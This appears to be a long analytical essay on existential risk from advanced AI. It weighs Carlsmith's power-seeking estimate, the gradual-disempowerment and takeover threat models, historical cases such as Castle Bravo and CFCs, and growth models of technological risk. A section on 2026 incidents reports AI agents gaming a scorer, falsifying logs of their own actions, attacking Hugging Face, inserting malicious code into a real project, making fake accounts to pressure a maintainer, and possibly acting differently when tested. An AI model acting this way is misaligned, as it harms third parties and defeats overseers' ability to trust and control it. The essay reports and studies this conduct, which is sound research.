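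In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares says he thinks a modest lead could still be decisive. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He argues that ability at hard problems comes in jumps, since a design for a new machine that is 90 percent right may not work at all. An AI with an internet connection could also earn money anonymously and hire people to do physical work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took years to build ones that could cross an ocean. He also finds it harder to describe how a takeover would happen without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking.

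### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and shop, but mainly because these systems cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour about 60 percent. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people.

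"Rentier states" depend less on their citizens because they get most of their income from sources such as oil, and they tend to be less responsive to the public than states that rely on taxes. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might also become less responsive. Culture's dependence on people has been a similar safeguard, because ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with those people. Ideas that spread among machines would not have this limit.

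In this account, people lose influence mainly because of competition, even if nobody wants that overall result. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country with slow human commanders fears one with fast machines. The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they can keep buying things, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

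In the milder ending that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but can't direct the economy or the state. In the harsher one, machines outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Both count as existential catastrophes on this account because the loss of influence is permanent. Someone who cares mainly about human welfare might disagree about the milder one.

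Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised against technologies they feared, and their expectations have changed what happened. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. On this view, fear of superintelligence could cause serious social conflict before any superintelligence exists.

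Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and that automated security forces could stop protests early. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to expect resistance, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed. Strikes would be people's most effective tactic, but they work only while employers need workers, so much depends on whether people object before most work has been automated.

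### Rule by a few people

Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff the police and the army. Those people can refuse orders, and if a government treats them or their families badly enough, they can overthrow it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. Their main concern is states that gradually stop serving any human interests, but the same machines would also help a small group that stayed in command.

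In this case the machines do exactly what their owners want. Research that makes AI obedient lowers the risk of a machine takeover but may make a human takeover easier. Humans would still make the decisions, so this would not count as machine control in the three-part chain of probabilities. But a human takeover could also be an existential catastrophe, because a regime that neither needs its subjects nor fears its soldiers might last indefinitely.

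### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known estimate for the first route, the seizure of power. The estimate concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. A system could do all three without being superintelligent.

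The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the total probability if the premise in that row were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 7.9% |
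| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
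| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

On the third premise, Carlsmith argues that developers select systems that behave well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that produce this behaviour. Making those goals fully reliable therefore looks very hard. But developers can also limit what a system can do, monitor it and restrict where they use it, and these measures together might be enough.

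Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI failures causing a trillion dollars in damage would go on to end human control. That much damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humanity losing control. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. He still gives this step a 40 percent probability, because a world that had already failed to prevent such damage would be in poor shape to prevent worse.

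Halving the probability of any premise halves the total. The more doubtful a premise is, the more the total can rise if that premise becomes more likely, so premises 3 and 5 matter most. If both were certain, the total would be 32 percent. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

If the systems already exist, the first premise is certain and the chance of catastrophe rises to 7.9 percent. The second premise is also hard to doubt now that companies compete to sell AI agents. If both premises are treated as certain, the chance is about 10 percent. A true superintelligence would be more capable than Carlsmith's definition requires, which should make the fifth premise in particular more likely.

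Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10 percent in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability, without the 2070 deadline, that the technology will destroy humanity's whole future. He also wrote that no developer, including his new employer, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

All these figures leave out gradual disempowerment. Without premises 1 and 6, Carlsmith's numbers give an 8.3 percent chance that machines take power once people can build them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people who avoid this have a 30 percent chance of handing over control gradually. The chance that machines end up in control is then:

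0.083 + 0.917 × 0.3 = 0.36

Most of that comes from the gradual route, for which nobody has produced an estimate as careful as Carlsmith's.

### Whether a long chain gives too low an answer

Soares thinks that splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities pushes the answer down. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 percent, so a six-step argument comes out near 1.5 percent and a three-step one near 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, from six premises, lies between the two. He also wrote a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives about the same total. Soares gave those three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, or 77 percent in all. He got 69 percent for the six, and took the difference as a sign that the longer chain had biased even him.

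Soares's estimate of 77 percent is about 17 times Carlsmith's combined estimate for the three premises. The largest part of the gap, a factor of almost 5, comes from their estimates of the chance that power-seeking systems would defeat humanity, because they disagree about whether the world would correct its mistakes in time. Their views on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power account for a factor of 2.7, and their different dates for AI account for a factor of only 1.3.

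The more precise version of this objection is about correlation between the premises. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that premises 3 and 5 each have a 10 percent chance of being true in a competent world and a 70 percent chance in an incompetent one. Each premise then has a 40 percent chance overall, as in Carlsmith's estimate. But someone who learns that premise 3 is true should conclude that the world is probably incompetent and raise the probability of premise 5 to 62.5 percent. Leaving it at 40 percent would put the probability that all the premises are true at 5.1 percent, when it should be 8.0 percent.

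Carlsmith tried to allow for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier ones. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a different sceptic who reasoned in stages, warns that people can intend to do this and still fail, because they find it hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. In his answer to Soares, Carlsmith accepted part of the point and said he was considering a higher probability for premise 5.

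Carlsmith does not accept that forecasts built as chains of required events are misleading in general. A forecast that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them does need several unlikely things to happen. He thinks three stages are close to the minimum for AI: it has to arrive, it has to be difficult to control, and people have to fail to control it.

Soares also proposed treating survival as a chain of conditions. If survival requires enough time, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these have chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. For instance, a less competent community could still solve an easy problem. This is a good reply, but the same caution applies to his own chain, since he acknowledges that catastrophe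 could occur even if some of his six premises are false.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* adds that avoiding catastrophe until 2070 would not mean that catastrophe had become extremely unlikely. The hazard rate could still be high after that date.

Other doubts lower the estimate. Carlsmith notes that his story describes a very specific future, and that specific visions of the future are usually wrong. He also discusses the subject mostly with people who chose to work on it because it worried them, which could make every premise look more plausible than it is. Correcting for that might lower each premise's probability by a few points, and these reductions compound across the six premises. Lowering each probability by a tenth cuts the overall estimate almost in half, to 2.7 percent.

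The evidence supports a substantial risk but not a specific figure. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10 percent is easier to defend than his original 5 percent, because the second premise is now close to settled and the premises are correlated.

### The case for near-certain doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Engineers train a modern AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it, so the goals behind that behaviour could be quite different from the ones they intended. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligence with slightly strange goals, they argue, would use the Earth's resources to pursue those goals rather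 than to keep people alive, and people would be unable to stop it.

Their most persuasive argument is that developers would get no second chance. Engineers usually make things safe by studying failures. This works for weak AI, but humanity could not recover from the first failure of a system able to defeat it. Developers therefore have to make such a system safe using only experience from weaker systems, which may behave differently because they could not win. Soares thinks expecting this to go well on the first try is like expecting new software to have no bugs.

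The weakest step in the argument is from goals that developers didn't intend to goals that leave no room for people. Training might miss its exact target and still produce a system that cares about people to some extent. Carlsmith also points out in the exchange with Soares that developers, unlike evolution, can watch for goals going astray and adjust the training. He expects years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which developers can learn from mistakes before they become fatal. A reader commented on the exchange that if the problem's difficulty is this uncertain, no one should be highly confident of disaster.

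Humanity may not even need exceptional skill to survive. *Success without dignity* argues that we have a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if research on the problem hardly grows. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to assign a high probability to catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence in a hurry, but they have no argument that rules out the luckier outcomes, which they would need to show that catastrophe is nearly certain.

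### The case that people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, the two critics of AI risk probabilities, argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between what a system can do and how much power it has. Intelligence doesn't give a machine a bank account, a factory or a vote, and people decide how much power to hand over. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, which have the same title, describe three stages: inventing a method, building products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. The last stage is usually slow, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, so a system would have to work reliably in minor roles before people trusted it with major ones.

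Controls on AI have the advantage of not requiring anyone to build a machine with perfect goals. Companies already limit employees' access, audit accounts and require two signatures, and these measures work fairly well on people whose motives nobody can inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that similar controls will be used on AI, that other AI systems will help enforce them, and that supervision will make up a growing share of human work.

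Competition between countries could remove the obstacles that normally slow adoption. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* notes that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones without these obstacles. Governments have suspended ordinary caution in wartime, and they might do so again if they believed a rival was close to superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related criticism that effects which arrive gradually at first may not stay gradual.

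Humans could also keep formal control while AI makes the decisions in practice. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan said in an interview he could foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. If executives can overrule the AI but never have a good reason to, their position is very close to the milder form of gradual disempowerment.

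Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will greatly outperform people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. If they are right, people would keep control largely because no machine had become fully superintelligent. This part of their case does not help if we assume that superintelligence exists. The rest still does, but it depends on people maintaining controls over a system that is much better than they are at finding ways around those controls.

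### What the incidents of 2026 add

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents gained access that nobody had granted them. These incidents are relevant to the idea that AI has only the power people give it.

In the first, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR. These agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work of fooling the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that this went beyond their tasks.

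The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This fits Bostrom's argument that even a modest goal can give a machine a reason to seek access and interfere with oversight. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so copies of a model can cooperate on a large scale without being told to. But the agents were trying to get a passing grade, and Wijk and colleagues found no broader plan.

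The agents did try to falsify the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports false entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small, easily noticed trials. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read most of the material. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards from the investigation.

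The second incident occurred during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted.

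In October, AISI published a further investigation of why this happened. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. A model can therefore answer correctly about a rule and still break it while pursuing a task, which is a problem for any plan that relies on asking AI systems about their values.

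Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed about how people would react to such events. Soares predicted that the world would waste its warnings, as he thinks it wasted the pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to nuclear power, where fairly small accidents led to large restrictions. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls that incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. So far the reactions fit neither prediction neatly. AISI changed its testing procedures and spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand full transcripts. These steps are useful but fall far short of the research bans that Carlsmith imagined after a disaster that killed millions.

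### Why present misbehaviour says little about superintelligence

Both incidents happened in unusual conditions. AISI had given its agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and many of the agents at OpenAI had tasks they could not solve honestly. Incidents also attract more attention than uneventful tests. A few months earlier, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case.

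The causes are also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions a full investigation would have to answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If the behaviour comes from a flaw in how companies reward models for passing tests, companies may be able to fix it long before anyone builds superintelligence. If it is a general result of training systems to pursue goals persistently, it will probably get worse as the systems become more capable.

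The incidents should still raise estimates of the risk a little. Suppose they were twice as likely to happen if Carlsmith's third premise is true than if it is false. His credence in that premise would then rise from 40 to 57 percent, and his total estimate from 5.1 to 7.3 percent. A larger change would need evidence that the behaviour survives better training, or that models seek power for purposes beyond their immediate task.

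Good behaviour by current models is also weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. People caught these agents partly because the agents were clumsy and left records, and a superintelligence that wanted to hide its aims would be much better at hiding them. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but these models also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore partly reflect how they behave when they think they are being tested.

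## Past technologies whose dangers were discovered late

People have often used technologies before they understood them. A few well-documented cases show how long a danger can stay hidden and what limited the damage once people noticed it. These cases help in judging whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb released 15 megatons.

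The fuel was a compound of lithium, which has two common forms. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7. The designers relied on the lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that feeds the fusion reaction, and expected the lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But the lithium-7 also produced tritium in the explosion.

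In *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts the common claim that Castle Bravo's designers simply overlooked lithium-7, because they were already planning a test that used only lithium-7, though they expected poor results. If he is right, they had considered how lithium-7 would behave but predicted it incorrectly.

The extra yield was only one cause of the disaster. Ten of the 15 megatons came from fission, which creates large amounts of radioactive debris. The bomb also went off at the surface of a coral reef, and coral breaks into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly, while they are still highly radioactive. The debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. It reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

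The planners could have learned about this danger two years earlier. In 1952 a test called Mike, also on a coral reef, produced similar fallout, but the wind blew it over open sea, and technicians seem to have measured radiation only on the islands. Wellerstein explains that many planners wrongly concluded that Mike had produced very little fallout.

The remote site and emergency evacuations limited the immediate harm. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test caused worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Outsiders helped bring about the change. Nielsen notes that the American government at first denied harming the islanders, and that the physicist Joseph Rotblat published a paper proving otherwise.

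The older fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere proved unfounded. After Edward Teller raised it in 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first atomic test confirmed this in 1945. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues concluded that the much hotter explosion of a hydrogen bomb would not ignite it either, because the hot gas would radiate energy away faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei released it.

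Bostrom imagines a world in which the air could burn and the reason was as easy to miss as the behaviour of lithium-7. All life on Earth would have ended in 1945. An estimate of risk therefore has to include the chance that the calculation behind it is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and after such a mistake the real chance is one in ten. The overall chance is then:

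0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times the official figure of one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Extra time for checking would lower the risk, but developers who face competitors may not have that time. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might have gone ahead because they feared Germany would build the bomb first.

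### Leaded petrol and CFCs

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and by 1924 several workers at plants making the additive had died. But nobody had established whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would harm the public, and scientists funded by the industry argued for decades that these amounts were harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

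Nielsen groups leaded petrol with asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs as inventions whose makers meant to help people. Critics warned of the dangers of each but made little headway, because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute.

Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, in 1928, as a safe replacement for the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, but they are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, and they later strengthened the treaty to phase CFCs out. Every member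 of the United Nations has joined it, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The treaty was easier than most because chemists had explained the mechanism before the damage became severe, only a few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. Luck also played a part. The chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead, the world might have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s.

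The dates help to show how speed matters. It took 46 years to discover the danger and another 13 to agree on a treaty. Suppose both the use of CFCs and the science of the atmosphere had advanced twice as fast. Chemists would have found the danger after 23 years, with about as much CFC in the air as before or somewhat less. But if diplomats had still needed 13 years, production would have grown in that time as much as it otherwise would in 26. Even balanced acceleration can therefore do extra harm when the institutions that respond to a danger don't speed up with the technology. Nielsen worries about this in the case of superintelligence, since defence against new threats often moves at the speed of institutions. (Later models of when to adopt a technology of unknown harm treat the waiting time formally.)

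### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, such as leaded petrol and CFCs, are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

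Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Much devastation of this kind would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover.

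| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons | Whoever launches a nuclear attack first survives almost unharmed |
| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Greenhouse gases warm the Earth by 15 or 20 degrees |
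| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody means to release | A physics experiment converts the planet into a strange form of matter |

CFCs did their damage in the same way as Bostrom's type 2b vulnerability, through many small harms that added up. Castle Bravo was a small version of type 0, in which a technology has a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, humanity is not necessarily doomed, because much stronger policing and global governance might stabilise a vulnerable world. Those remedies are also dangerous, in part because automated surveillance could support a permanent tyranny.

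In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. Every technology depends on others, so researchers who understand these connections could map them, identify catastrophic technologies in advance and avoid developing them. This is a good proposal for dangers that follow from known science, such as engineered viruses. It would have done little about CFCs, because nobody could have predicted their danger before chemists understood the stratosphere. A public map could also help people who want to cause harm. Bostrom describes the same dilemma in a hypothetical world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. There, the physicist Leo Szilard could persuade colleagues to keep the secret only by telling it to them.

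Nielsen agrees with much of Bostrom's argument but thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the hypothesis is true or false, because vulnerability is a matter of degree and changes with technology and institutions. The number of possible technologies grows so quickly that people will never invent most of them, so the ideas and institutions that guide research affect which dangers people face.

On this account, markets supply safety well when customers feel the harm quickly and can see its cause. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, partly because crashes are so costly to the companies responsible. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with leaded petrol and CFCs. Safety can also be expensive when the danger can't be removed from the product itself. Matches can't be made to light only harmless fires, and in 2014 the United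 States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, which includes safer materials, meeting the fire code, and detecting and responding to fires.

Nielsen's version is more useful for policy because it focuses on things people can change. But Bostrom's worry remains, because even good institutions might have no chance to respond to a technology that was cheap, hidden and lethal enough.

### What a record of survival proves

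Humanity has made thousands of inventions and survived them all. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate future risk from such a record. If each invention is a ball drawn from an urn, and a black ball is one humanity would not survive, the rule starts by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely. After n safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is about 1 percent after 100 safe draws. The chance of at least one black ball in the next hundred draws is then about 50 percent. In this model, inventing twice as fast doubles the risk per year but leaves the risk per invention unchanged.

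The starting assumption is very pessimistic, because it gives the first invention a 50 percent chance of destroying civilisation. A starting assumption that such inventions are rare would give a much lower figure.

A more serious problem is that the rule treats all draws as alike. Most past inventions, such as ploughs and looms, could hardly have destroyed civilisation, so surviving them is no evidence about engineered viruses or superintelligence. If only five of the hundred inventions were powerful enough to count, the rule puts the risk from the next invention of that kind at 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent. If none were, the risk stays at the rule's starting value of 50 percent. The record may also include near misses that look like successes, as the Mike test did. Nielsen mentions two occasions in the Cold War when one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

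Only survivors can examine the record of past technologies. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each make 100 inventions. If every invention has a 1 percent chance of destroying its makers, about 366 civilisations survive. If the chance is 5 percent, about six do. In both cases, all the survivors find that none of their inventions destroyed them. Someone who regards survival as an event that might not have happened will conclude that this record favours the lower risk by about 62 to 1, while someone who reasons that survivors could never have found any other record will conclude that it favours neither.

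For natural hazards, this problem turns out to be manageable. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the chance of surviving t years at a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is only about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about 2 million years old. At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is:

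e^(−2,000,000 ÷ 870,000) ≈ 0.1

This is the basis of the limit on natural risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, but it rules out higher rates much less firmly than the one-in-a-million test does.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then check how far observer selection could distort these bounds. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would have a short history, whereas humans have a long one. If science can arise by chance at any time, allowing for selection changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bounds fail if science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, but the researchers find such rigid timing implausible. The fossil record of other mammals, which is less subject to this bias, also fits their results.

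Human-made risk has no comparable bound. The test that puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 per year can also be applied to the 81 years that humanity has survived with nuclear weapons. It then rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35, even before allowing for selection effects. The test cannot be applied to a technology that nobody has built, because there are no years of survival to count.

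Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a reason to think that the extinction risk from human technology exceeds the natural risk, though the lack of an upper bound does not itself show that the risk is high. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, then at the lower odds the risk that year would have been about 1 in 3,000, some 290 times the annual bound of 1 in 870,000 on natural extinction risk.

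### Weighing the benefits of science against its dangers

These harms also have to be weighed against the benefits of faster progress. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. People would lose some income and health, but the pause would also delay by a year the start of a "time of perils", expected in about 2037, when small groups could use synthetic biology to cause much deadlier pandemics.

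Clancy explains the trade-off through a parent who can delay science by one year. Call the extra yearly chance of dying in the time of perils d. The delay spares the child one year of that danger, and it also protects the grandchild, who would never be born if the child died. But the grandchild loses the benefits of a year of science, which Clancy puts at 0.125 percent of a lifetime's wellbeing from higher income and 0.261 percent from longer life. Science is worth continuing if:

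2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

This holds if d is below about 0.19 percent. In Clancy's fuller models, the break-even point is 0.13 to 0.15 percent. These models assume that discoveries take 74 years on average to benefit people worldwide, while an engineered virus could spread within weeks. They also include a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply.

For the dangers, Clancy adapts forecasts from the 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which superforecasters and specialists debated each other.

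| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying each year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction each year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better, in years of present world wellbeing | About 19,000 to 91,000 | About 95 to 470 |

Both groups' estimates of extra deaths are far below the break-even point. If extinction is left out, the benefits of science therefore far outweigh its harms, and Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 60 to 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

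The risk of extinction could reverse the answer. A pause is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than a few centuries of the present world by the experts' figures, or tens of thousands of years by the superforecasters' figures. Someone who expects civilisation to last a million years and values those years equally would favour a pause on either forecast.

Clancy nevertheless favours faster science, and gives a rough calculation. There is a one-in-four chance that the experts are right about the danger. If they are, there is a 50 percent chance that a pause could still help, since the dangerous discoveries may already be public. There is also a 50 percent chance that faster science would not shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner, an argument that growth models examine more formally. Multiplying these gives:

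0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

So there is about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. The first number now looks too low, because superforecasters in the same tournament underestimated AI progress more than the other participants did, and Clancy expects AI to lower the barriers to making bioweapons. Giving the two groups even odds of being right doubles the result to about 12 percent. Clancy accepts that even a small chance of a large enough loss could outweigh the benefits, but distrusts a model that extrapolates so far beyond experience and declines to calculate an overall answer.

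Clancy instead treats faster science and lower risk as separate aims and recommends funding both. Economists generally advise a different policy for each problem, and many governments try to cut carbon emissions with clean energy rather than by halting growth. Most projects that speed up science have little effect on the risk of catastrophe, so Clancy would judge them on their ordinary benefits and fund safety work alongside them. Unusually dangerous research, such as making viruses more infectious, would be an exception.

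This works only if people can remove a danger without giving up the technology. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could keep useful and harmful techniques apart for more than a few years. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample because people kept their refrigerators and gave up only the harmful chemical. Clancy's model leaves out the risks of AI itself, for which a safe substitute may be harder to find. An AI system with enough knowledge of viruses to design a gene therapy also has much of the knowledge needed to design a weapon.

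## Growth models in which faster progress changes the risk of catastrophe

Clancy's rough calculation included a 50 percent chance that faster science would not shorten the time of perils. Growth models help explain what that chance depends on. The best-developed one, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, implies that someone who cared only about humanity's long-run survival should often want technology to advance faster, a conclusion that surprises many people worried about existential risk.

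Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper began in 2019 as a draft by Aschenbrenner alone, and its argument has changed a good deal since. The December 2024 version contains a full derivation. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

### When only the level of technology matters

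Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, which keeps rising. The hazard rate at each level depends on the balance between any dangerous abilities it includes, such as engineering viruses, and any protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly.

Each level of technology adds to the total risk by its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. If A is the level, δ(A) its hazard rate and X the cumulative risk, one can add up the same total over time or over levels:

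X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

The speed of progress, dA/dt, appears only as a divisor, so doubling it over any range of A halves the risk from that range, even if the hazard there is high and rising.

Suppose that, at the normal speed of technological progress, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year for the next 50 years and 0.5 percent a year for the following 40, after which technology is perfectly safe. The table gives the cumulative chance of a catastrophe by each date.

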